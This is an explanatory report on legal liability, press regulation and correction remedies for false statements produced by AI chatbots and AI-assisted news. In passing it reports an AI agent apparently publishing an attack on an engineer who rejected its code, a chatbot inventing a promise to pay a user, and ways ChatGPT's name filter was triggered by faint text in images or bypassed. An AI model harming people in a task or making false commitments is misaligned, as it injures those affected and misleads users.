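In January 2026, a Chinese court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise to pay a user. Sixth Tone reports that the user, named Liang, asked the chatbot about a university in June 2025, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang disproved this, the chatbot offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed. The court held that an AI has no legal personality. It also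 found that the developer had met its obligations by warning users about possible errors, according to City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*.

Neither Rivers nor the Chinese court treated the chatbot as a legal person, yet they reached opposite results. The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada's bot was describing the airline's own fares to someone about to buy a ticket. Liang was using a general-purpose chatbot and had little reason to think its developer compensated users for the chatbot's wrong answers.

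American courts have decided little on this question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) reports that a federal court in California ruled against a man who had complained to the newsletter platform Substack about an anonymous blog. His claim over a support chatbot's assurances failed on its facts, but a different claim might succeed. By June 2026 DLA Piper had found no American decision comparable to Hamm or *Moffatt*. However, a California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A business can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

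Some errors hurt the business without leading to a lawsuit. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a support bot at Cursor, an AI coding company, told a developer in April 2025 that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed.

### What developers promise their business customers

A business that has to pay for its bot's error may want the developer to reimburse it, but the standard contracts make this difficult. Under the version of OpenAI's services agreement that the US government approved in April 2026, the customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and does not guarantee accuracy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to decide "where human review is appropriate" and to tell their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

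That last duty is awkward for customer-service bots, because people use them to avoid searching the company's website. Rivers thought Air Canada's customers should not have to double-check its chatbot's answers. A business that displays the warning Anthropic requires meets its duty to Anthropic, but a court may still hold it liable to its customers.

Both developers do offer an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's legal liability, for intellectual property claims. An example would be a photographer suing a retailer whose bot reproduced a photograph. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude some of these claims, including those where the customer ignored or switched off relevant safety features. Neither company's standard indemnity covers defamation or misleading advice.

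The contracts also limit what a customer can recover if it sues the developer for breach, usually to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's agreement lifts this cap for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. The current version, dated 1 January 2026, still has the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' change-tracking page, *OpenAI Business Terms*.

Customers also agree to indemnify the developer, and OpenAI's terms are broader than Anthropic's. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could require a customer to cover third-party claims related to the customer's application or content. The liability cap did not apply to this duty, so a retailer that paid a few thousand dollars for the model could owe far more if someone sued OpenAI over the retailer's bot. The government version of the agreement omits the duty, but a small retailer is unlikely to get OpenAI to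 drop it. Anthropic's customers agree to cover only claims related to the inputs and data they or their users provide, or to certain prohibited uses. If the model invents an accusation in ordinary use, the resulting claim probably falls outside this indemnity, although Anthropic could argue that the user's question was an input.

These contracts bind only the companies that signed them. They do not stop an injured person from suing the developer, and they give the deployer no defence against that person.

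### Insurance

Many businesses have commercial general liability insurance. In the standard American policy, Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and slander. A customer's purely financial loss, like Moffatt's, normally falls outside both, so the business would need professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions cover.

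Older policies did not mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI errors they had not considered when setting premiums. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions. One form, set out in its *Exclusion* (2025), removes Coverage B for injury "arising out of" generative AI. A broader form applies the exclusion to both coverages, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

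The narrower form matters most for defamation because it removes the part of the policy that would normally pay a libel claim. It defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so a bot that only displays answers written by employees would probably not count. The definition makes no exception for businesses that license their model.

*Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, a trade press report, says insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions. The insurance broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* says the broader form is beginning to appear on policies. Neither source shows how many businesses have lost cover, and each business has to check its own policy. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers more often exclude AI risks than expressly agree to cover them.

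In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering specialist insurance through Lloyd's of London for claims over underperforming AI tools. The policy pays if a system performs worse than the insurer expected. A business could therefore have trouble claiming for a single false accusation by a bot whose overall error rate had not changed.

### Example: a retailer's bot accuses a repairer

Suppose an American appliance retailer runs a customer-service bot on a licensed model. A customer asks about a local repairer, and the bot replies that he was convicted of fraud. He has no convictions. The customer cancels a booking with him and hires someone more expensive.

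| Who makes the claim | Against whom | Ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairer | Retailer | Defamation | Proving that the retailer was negligent |
| Repairer | Developer | Defamation, including negligent design | Showing that the developer was at fault for this answer |
| Customer | Retailer | Negligent misrepresentation | Proving reasonable reliance and a financial loss |
| Retailer | Developer | Breach of contract | No promise of accuracy, and a cap on damages |
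| Retailer | Its insurer | Cover for libel claims | A generative AI exclusion |

The repairer has a stronger case than many of the claimants who have sued Google or OpenAI. He can name a person who read the accusation, believed it and cancelled a job. He would argue that a careful retailer would have stopped its bot from discussing named people's criminal records, which have nothing to do with selling appliances. The retailer might reply that nobody could have predicted the question. That reply would be much weaker if the repairer had complained and the bot then repeated the accusation.

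Unlike a company using its own model, the retailer can also argue under Section 230 that the accusation came from "another information content provider", namely the developer. The repairer would answer that the retailer helped create the text by configuring the bot and writing its instructions. He could add that the retailer owns the output under the developer's contract, though ownership does not settle who created it. The retailer's argument is untested, and even if it succeeded, the repairer could still sue the developer.

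The customer's claim would be small, perhaps the extra cost of the second repairer. It would also be less certain to succeed than Moffatt's, because a shop has no special knowledge of other people's criminal records.

Suppose a court orders the retailer to pay the repairer $60,000, and the retailer's own lawyers cost another $40,000. With ordinary Coverage B, the insurer would normally pay most of the $100,000, but if the policy has an AI exclusion, the retailer would probably have to pay all of it. Even if the retailer could show that the developer had broken the contract, the cap would usually limit its recovery to the $5,000 it had paid for the model over the previous year.

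If the repairer sued the developer too, the retailer might also have to pay the developer's damages and legal fees under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, but probably not under Anthropic's. A contractor that set up the bot might share the cost if it had promised in its contract with the retailer to test for false accusations. Otherwise an uninsured retailer would bear nearly the whole loss, even though the developer's model generated the false claim of a conviction.

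## News organisations and broadcasters: codes and incidents

Newspapers and broadcasters face the same lawsuits as a retailer that uses a chatbot, but many also have editorial responsibility under a press code or broadcasting licence. British regulators have applied their existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. No regulator enforces an accuracy code for American newspapers, so the rules come from newsrooms' own policies and, at some outlets, union contracts.

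| Rules | Who answers for an error | Who enforces them | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's Broadcasting Code | The broadcaster | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | An order to broadcast a correction or Ofcom's findings, a fine or, for most commercial channels, loss of the licence |
| Editors' Code of Practice | The newspaper, magazine or news site | The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) | An order to publish a correction or IPSO's ruling; a fine of up to £1 million for serious and systemic failures |
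| The Philadelphia Inquirer's AI policy | The newspaper | Its own management | Whatever management decides, such as a correction or disciplinary action |

### Broadcasters

UK broadcasters must report news with "due accuracy". The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, explains that "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. A reporter at the scene of an explosion may therefore give an early casualty figure that later proves wrong, as long as viewers understand that it is provisional. After a significant mistake in the news, the broadcaster should normally admit and correct it on air quickly. The standard for other factual programmes is looser. They must not "materially mislead" the audience, and Ofcom applies that rule only to errors that risk harm or offence.

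In its 2023 *Note to Broadcasters Synthetic media including deepfakes*, Ofcom explained how the Code applies to synthetic media, meaning material that AI has generated or altered. It pointed to its existing rules on accuracy, misleading material and fairness, and said it was confident that they would protect audiences. This is reasonable because the rules concern what viewers saw and heard. A news script containing an invented criminal conviction breaches the same rule whether a reporter or a model wrote it. Under the fairness rules, Ofcom cannot award damages to a person falsely accused on air, but it can make the broadcaster air a summary of its decision.

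Enforcement is harder. The person shown in a deepfake will probably recognise it as false, but a wrong date in a script drafted by a model looks like any other mistake. A recording shows what the broadcaster transmitted, not how its staff made the programme, so Ofcom may never learn that AI was involved. Viewers must also normally take complaints about the BBC to the BBC first, according to Ofcom's *Section seven*, its web page on fairness.

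### Newspapers

IPSO regulates most of Britain's national newspapers, though not The Guardian or the Financial Times. The publishers have signed contracts that give IPSO its authority and include the Editors' Code (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, *The Code in full*).

Under Clause 1 of the Code, publishers must take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information. They must also correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. These duties are separate, so a newspaper that checked a story properly and was still deceived has not breached the first, but it breaches the second if it refuses to print a correction.

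Using AI changes neither duty. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, written for IPSO, Steigenberger says that the Code applies to everything a publisher prints, whatever tools its staff used, and that responsibility "always rests with the publisher". IPSO's chief executive, Charlotte Dewar, had already taken the same position in 2023, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *Watchdog warns editors to be vigilant in use of robots*.

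Regulators have published more statements of this kind than rulings on particular AI-written articles. However, IPSO's March 2026 ruling in *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* suggests what an editor would have to prove. The Telegraph had published an article about a couple, supposedly bankers earning £345,000 a year, who could no longer afford five holidays because of school fees. The freelance journalist Ian Fraser could find no other trace of them online, and the family photographs were stock images from 2012 and 2014. The newspaper apologised but cited confidentiality and would not tell IPSO how the article was produced. According to Press Gazette's *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published*, IPSO replied that publications must show what steps they took to avoid inaccuracy. It upheld the complaint and ordered The Telegraph to publish the ruling.

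The case was not about AI, but an editor who had published a model's draft unread would find the same demand very hard to meet, because there would be no steps to describe. IPSO also demands more than American defamation law does, because it expects the publisher to produce evidence that it took care. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence that the company was careless.

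AI can also overload the complaints system. In May 2026 IPSO said it had received nearly 25,000 accuracy complaints about newspapers' coverage of remarks by the head of London's Southbank Centre, and it suspected that AI had generated many of them. *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over 'AI-generated' Misan Harriman complaints* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that the regulator asked the UK's data-protection authority for guidance. A complaint drafted with AI may still be correct, but a regulator that relies on readers to find errors will work more slowly if its staff first have to sort through thousands of near-identical messages.

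### A newsroom's own rules

The Philadelphia Inquirer tells its readers that it is responsible for what it reports "regardless of the tools used in its creation". Human journalists must edit and vet any story produced with AI support, and the story must meet the paper's usual standards. The Inquirer also expects other news organisations that supply it with articles to follow compatible AI principles, and it periodically reviews their practices.

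Most newsrooms with AI policies go further and ban generative AI for writing and image creation, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Bloomberg's head of editorial standards told the magazine that nothing is published there without human oversight. But if staff ignore such a policy, readers cannot appeal to anyone outside the newsroom, and some of the outlets in the incidents below broke their own rules.

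### Errors that got past an editor

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing personal-finance articles drafted by an in-house AI tool. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to learn that AI had been used. One article wrongly stated that $10,000 in a savings account paying 3 per cent would earn $10,300 in a year; the correct figure is $300. After the news site Futurism exposed the errors in January 2023, CNET reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, acknowledged the mistakes in a note to readers. CNET changed the byline, made the disclosure more visible and paused the project.

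CNET had assigned a human editor to every article, but nobody redid the arithmetic, and Guglielmo wrote that the plagiarism checker had either missed copied phrases or not been used properly. Requiring a person to review each item does not help much if that person reads for style and assumes the numbers are right.

Ars Technica, another technology site, had a written policy and a reporter who specialised in AI. On 13 February 2026 it published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent had apparently responded by publishing an attack on him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article quoted. Two days later the site's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), and retracted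 the article.

The reporter, Benj Edwards, said he had been working in bed with a fever. He tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an experimental AI tool. When the tool refused because the post discussed harassment, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, mistook it for the original wording and did not check it against the blog. He and his co-author had written the article themselves.

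Ars Technica required staff to label AI-generated material, but Edwards didn't realise he was using any, so the rule could not have caught this error. Either the reporter or an editor could have caught it in minutes by comparing each quotation with the blog post.

Fisher apologised on behalf of the outlet, but Edwards lost his job. Harrison Dupré first reported the dismissal in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards had publicly taken "full responsibility" and said his co-author was not to blame. The site also promised readers a guide to how it uses AI. A guide and a dismissal both press individual reporters to be careful, but neither adds a second person to check quotations.

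Shambaugh might have had no case in court. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation shows actual malice only if the change materially alters its meaning. An accurate paraphrase in quotation marks could therefore fall short of actual malice. It is still a serious failure for a newsroom, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the person used those words.

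### Text that nobody in the newsroom read

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times included a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten of them did not exist, including *Tidewater Dreams*, a climate novel credited to Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer had carried the same supplement. Both papers had licensed it from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, and King Features had got the list from a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia. He admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the titles.

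Buscaglia, King Features and the newspapers could each have exposed the invented books by searching for the titles in a library catalogue, but each apparently relied on someone earlier in the chain. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the Sun-Times's owner, wrote that the supplement was published without review by the newspaper's editorial team and without a label showing that an outside company had produced it. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition, did not charge subscribers for it and said it would label licensed material and hold it to the newspaper's own standards. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia.

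Nobody could have sued for defamation over most of this list, since praise for a nonexistent novel hardly damages the reputation of its supposed author. Readers, though, plainly saw the Sun-Times as the publisher, because they had bought a newspaper with its name on the front and most had never heard of King Features. The Inquirer's rule about outside suppliers addresses this risk, but a supplier's promise to follow good principles is a weaker protection than checking that the books exist.

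The political news site Politico had products that generated AI text, and its journalists used their union contract to force a change. The contract, ratified in 2024, required 60 days' notice and bargaining before Politico introduced AI tools that would substantially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

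The union objected to two products. "Live Summaries" posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. "Report-Builder", developed with Capitol AI, wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to journalists' articles. Before the hearing, NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the house style bars, and that Politico quietly removed errors without publishing corrections. Report-Builder allegedly described *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling overturned in 2022, as still being law and made up lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist.

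The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that both products had gone out without human editing, contained errors and breached the contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work on accuracy and accountability, so his conclusion covers only two unedited products from 2024 and 2025. These details come from the winning side, but Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would follow through on their commitments. Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025) prints their statement in full.

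After months of negotiation, Politico agreed in 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, 2026). This went much further than the correction a press regulator would normally order. The union also had an advantage over outside complainants, because its members knew how the newsroom usually edited copy and could see that these products bypassed that process. However, most newsrooms have no contract like Politico's. Politico had also broken its duty to give notice as well as its duty of oversight, so the outcome does not show that inaccuracy alone would have ended the products.

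### News under another publisher's name

A newsroom can choose whether to use AI in its own articles, but another company's AI can still introduce errors into its news. In December 2024 an iPhone alert carrying the BBC's name falsely told some users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. Apple's software had introduced the error when summarising BBC notifications. It also garbled headlines from Sky News, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

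The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple made summaries for news and entertainment apps "temporarily unavailable" in a test version of its software, as it told Silicon Republic (2025). The remaining summaries appeared in italics, with a warning that they might contain mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard that no newsroom could meet either. Apple brought news summaries back in September 2025 as an opt-in feature, with a warning that summarising might change a headline's meaning.

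Apple is more plausibly the publisher of the false alert than the BBC. The BBC's headlines were accurate, and its editors had no chance to read the summary before users did. The Munich court's reasoning supports this view, since the accusation in that case appeared in none of the sources. Apple could reply that its software was only shortening messages that users had asked to receive. But readers would naturally blame the BBC, because its name was on the alert, and the BBC had no way to correct it. A newspaper that printed the same sentence would have breached the Editors' Code, but Apple had not signed any code. A defamation claim would also have been doubtful, because a false report that a man shot himself does not clearly harm his reputation.

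The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning has a much clearer complaint about damage to his reputation. On 11 October 2023, the default homepage of Microsoft's Edge browser in Ireland showed his photograph with the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". Fanning had no connection with the trial. The defendant was another broadcaster, whom the media could not legally name and whom the court later acquitted. According to RTÉ, the broadcaster where Fanning works, the article referred to sexual activity with a child under 12.

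The article came from BNN Breaking, a Hong Kong news site. Former employees told Hill and Hsu of The New York Times that BNN had them paraphrase other outlets' articles with an AI tool. The original article did not name the defendant, so the tool presumably searched for a picture of a "prominent Irish broadcaster" and found one of Fanning. At first, staff checked the tool's articles for errors. Then it began to produce hundreds or even thousands a day, and BNN's founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, told one journalist to concentrate on those with many readers, such as articles republished on Microsoft's news portal MSN. The Fanning article was republished there. Its byline named Kasturi Chakraborty, who said the tool had assigned her name at random. An angry reader wrote to tell her she should be ashamed.

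MSN removed the article the next day, after Fanning's solicitor contacted Microsoft. Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft in January 2024. BNN responded by accusing him of "desperate tactics" in an article, and stopped publishing that April. Microsoft ended its licence with BNN, under which it had republished the site's articles and shared the advertising revenue.

BNN was clearly a publisher, but a defunct Hong Kong website may never pay damages, so Microsoft's position matters more. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary told Fanning's lawyers that it was the company responsible for articles shown to users in Ireland. It also argued that it was only an intermediary under the EU's e-commerce directive, according to The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case* (2024). The Digital Services Act has since taken over that directive's hosting exemption. At the January hearing, the judge let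 Fanning serve his claim on BNN in Hong Kong and put off deciding whether he could also serve it on the subsidiary's American parent. The judge did not rule on who had published the article.

Unlike Google in the Munich case, Microsoft did not write the accusation. If the exemption applies, Microsoft's quick removal of the article would be a strong defence. But it had chosen BNN as a supplier and put the article on its homepage. The EU's Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a service can lose the exemption by taking an active role, for example by promoting particular offers. In the *YouTube* and *Cyando* cases (2021), it held that automatically recommending users' uploads is not enough to lose the exemption. MSN falls between these two positions, because software selected some of its articles, but only from publishers Microsoft had licensed.

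Without the exemption, Microsoft could still use a defence in Irish law for those who took reasonable care and are not the author, editor or publisher of a statement. The court would then have to examine how Microsoft vetted BNN. Hill and Hsu found that individual BNN journalists appeared to publish long articles as often as several times a minute, which no human reporter can do. A licensing department could have noticed this before any of the articles reached MSN.

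### How the errors came to light

The known incidents leave out errors that went undetected and checks that worked, and the most embarrassing cases get the most coverage. Shambaugh recognised the false quotations because they were attributed to him, readers looked for the books on the Sun-Times's list, another news site examined CNET's articles, and Politico's reporters saw the summaries on their own homepage. An error that nobody is in a position to notice, such as a wrong figure in a report on a council budget, may never come to light. Outlets also don't usually announce that an editor caught an invented quotation before publication.

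Only CNET reported what share of its AI-drafted articles it had corrected. The figure was 53 per cent, but the corrections ranged from the compound-interest mistake to incomplete company names. CNET did not report an equally strict review of articles written by its staff, so the figure cannot show how much worse the AI was. Fisher said that Ars Technica had reviewed recent work and found no further problems, but did not say how many articles it had checked. A fair comparison would need a random sample of AI-assisted and ordinary articles, and reviewers who did not know which were which. Accuracy audits of AI assistants count errors across a fixed set of questions, but they test chatbots' answers about the news, not the articles that newsrooms edit and publish.

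## Correcting a false statement that a model can generate again

When CNET found errors in 41 of its AI-drafted articles, its editors could rewrite the wrong sentences and add a note to each article about the change. Every reader had seen the same sentence on the same page, so anyone who returned would find the note. Press codes assume this kind of text when they require a prompt and prominent correction.

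A chatbot generates a new answer each time, so two people who ask about the same man may receive different accusations, and a third may receive none. The answers stay in private accounts, so neither the man nor a journalist can look up what other users were shown. The system may also repeat a false claim after a complaint, as James Keene alleges Google's AI Overviews did. Deleting one answer achieves little unless the company also changes what the system generates next time.

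| Remedy | What changes | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a name | The system stops whenever the name appears | Developer or deployer |
| Filter a claim | The system withholds answers that link the person to the accusation | Developer or deployer |
| Repair a source | A web page that the system reads | The page's owner; a search company can also stop using the page |
| Check answers against sources | The system removes claims that its source pages do not support | Whoever runs the search and answer system |
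| Edit or retrain the model | The model's internal numbers | Developer |

### Blocking a name

In November 2024 Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error message and ended the conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect. One is Jonathan Turley, a law professor. ChatGPT had falsely accused him of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that never existed. Another is Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection regulator who had asked OpenAI to block content about him.

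The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain was also on the list. He asked OpenAI why and described its answer in an essay for The Atlantic, reprinted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). The company said it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about those people. Zittrain had never complained, but someone at OpenAI had tested a few professors' names in about 2023 and added his after seeing the results. The filter was a patch from early that year. It seemed to act on text the model had already composed, since ChatGPT sometimes produced a few syllables of his name before stopping.

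Blocking a name reliably stops accusations that use that exact name, but it also blocks true statements about the person and affects everyone who shares the name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake, and lifted the block. Riley Goodside, who worked at Scale AI, showed that strangers could also exploit the filter by putting the name in faint type inside an image, which could end a conversation without the user knowing why.

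The block was also easy to avoid. ChatGPT processed Zittrain's name normally if it included his middle initial. More seriously, the filter did not cover OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses use its models. A retailer's customer-service bot using the API could have repeated the accusation against Turley even while the filter stopped ChatGPT from writing his name.

Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, may have been the first person whose name the company blocked. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct this. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), from a Taiwanese outlet that also sells reputation services, cites a Canberra Times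 report from February 2024 that Hood dropped his claim mainly because of the cost. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI acted by the deadline and Hood kept the option to sue.

The Canberra Times reported that OpenAI had changed how a newer version of ChatGPT described Hood, while the older version showed an error message. Yet his name was still on Ars Technica's list that December. Blocking his name is a poor correction, because it also stops the chatbot from telling users that he was the whistleblower.

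### Filtering the claim or repairing the source

A narrower filter would let ChatGPT name Hood but stop it from calling him a criminal. A list of forbidden word combinations would work badly, because a rule against "Hood" and "bribery" in the same sentence would block the true story and miss an answer saying that he "served time for corruption". A second model could check whether each draft accuses Hood of a crime, in any wording. That model would sometimes be wrong, and it would need enough detail to distinguish this Brian Hood from others.

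Checking a reply before displaying it also takes time. Zittrain noted that ChatGPT sometimes revised an answer moments after displaying it, and that observers suspected this was because OpenAI did not want to delay every reply for a safety check. If a filter works this way, a user can read a false accusation before the filter removes it.

If an AI search answer repeats an error from a web page, the page's owner can correct the page. The error may remain in the answer until the search company's software reads the new version, or longer if other sites have copied the old one. Correcting a page does not help when the system invented the claim, as in the Munich case.

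Automatically comparing each answer with its source pages is more promising, because the company does not have to wait for a complaint or predict the wording. The software breaks a draft into claims, looks for support for each one and removes those without any. But a system that answers without searching has no source pages to check against. The check can also approve a false claim when the page describes somebody else with a similar name. Bing's alleged confusion of Jeffery Battle with a convicted man could have passed a loose check, because the other man's conviction was real.

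### Changing the model

Developers can also try to change the model itself. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a small part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to reworded questions. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such edits more widely in 2023 and found that they often failed to change related facts. If an edit changes who a man's father is, for example, the model's answers about his siblings should change too, but they may not. An edited model might stop generating the statement that a man murdered someone but still describe him as a former prisoner.

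Invented accusations are harder to correct than the location of a monument. The model may have no settled association to replace, and may guess a different crime each time. Retraining without certain documents does not help if no document contained the claim. Removing the few accurate pages about a private person could even make the guesses worse. A developer can train the model to say that it does not know who the person is, but has to check that the next model still does so.

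### The right to rectification

European data-protection law lets people demand a correction without suing for defamation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls the use of personal data must take every reasonable step to keep the data accurate. People can ask it to correct inaccurate data about them, or in some circumstances to erase it, and the organisation normally has one month to respond. They do not have to show that the organisation was careless or that anyone else saw the statement. The GDPR protects only living individuals, not companies.

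These differences matter to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Vienna privacy group noyb filed for him, nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Under the GDPR, the answer could be a breach even if only he saw it.

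Whether an invented statement counts as personal data is still disputed. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The answer about Holmen seems to qualify under that test, because it used his full name and presented the murders as news.

A taskforce of European regulators that examined ChatGPT's accuracy in May 2024 thought OpenAI's warnings about unreliable answers were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). It also observed that OpenAI steered people towards erasure when its technology made rectification too difficult, as quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. Erasure would suit Holmen, who had no public profile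 to correct, but Hood would benefit more from rectification because the true story is to his credit.

### noyb's complaints and the regulators

noyb had already complained to the Austrian authority in April 2024 about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to that complaint, OpenAI said it could block answers about him but could not correct the date alone. The Austrian authority decided that the case was not its responsibility alone, and the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025 (noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* gives the dates). noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the group's cases, still showed it as pending in October 2026.

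In Holmen's case, noyb asked the Norwegian authority in March 2025 to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI had sent Holmen what the complaint calls a template answer. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that OpenAI later said the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it was still reviewing the matter, according to The Decoder.

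By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb told the news agency AFP that the false information remained in the system (Dawn, 2025). Outsiders would find this difficult to verify. The model may have had only a tendency to generate the claim, without ever storing it as a sentence. A product that used the same model without web search could still repeat the claim.

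noyb wanted Norway to handle the complaint. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly did sales and had no real power over the model, and that only 22 employees there appeared in a LinkedIn search. The Irish Data Protection Commission nevertheless took over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. Holmen had then waited 20 months, whereas the doctor in Aachen obtained a court order against Google in less than four weeks.

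The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) covers the settlement of a related complaint about access to data. OpenAI explained that it did not index its training data by person. It could search for an exact identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of someone. OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training, and the Commission closed the case when the complainant did not reply to its last message. Such a filter would probably not have helped Holmen, because there was no murder report about him to remove.

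Italy's regulator acted sooner. According to Chiara (2025), it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and lifted the ban on the condition that OpenAI, among other things, give people a way to exercise their rights to rectification and erasure. It later fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because it found that Italy had no jurisdiction over the company. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the court did not find OpenAI innocent.

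By December 2026 neither noyb complaint had produced a final decision, so regulators had not settled what rectifying a model's output requires. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a new inquiry into X's use of personal data to train AI, but none into OpenAI. The regulator also received 45 per cent more cases than in 2024, which makes a quick decision less likely. People can act without waiting for regulators, because the GDPR also lets them sue in the country where they live and claim compensation for distress they can prove.

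### Complaint channels

People can use OpenAI's online privacy portal to ask the company to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says such requests may cover inaccurate information. According to 報新聞, applicants do not need an account, but they must explain the error and be ready to prove their identity. OpenAI reviews each request individually and does not guarantee approval. ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's privacy policy says corrections also depend on what the model can technically do.

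This route does not cover other companies' products. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* excludes content that the company processes for business customers through its API. Someone falsely accused by an airline's bot would have to complain to the airline, which can filter the bot's answers but usually cannot change the model.

Google has a feedback button below each AI Overview for reporting problems. Gemini has a similar button and a separate menu item for legal issues, and Google also accepts legal complaints through a web form. 報新聞 mentions no promise by either company to test whether a correction lasts or to tell other users about the error. A click on a feedback button is weak evidence that the people responsible knew of the falsehood, so anyone considering a lawsuit should use the legal form, as the Munich publishers eventually had to, and keep a dated copy.

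### American retraction statutes

Many American states, including Georgia, where Mark Walters sued, encourage people to ask for a correction before they go to court. California is stricter: anyone suing a newspaper, broadcaster or regular news site must demand a correction within 20 days of learning about the statement. The publisher then has three weeks to run one about as prominently as the original. If the claimant makes no demand, or the publisher complies, the claimant can recover only provable financial losses.

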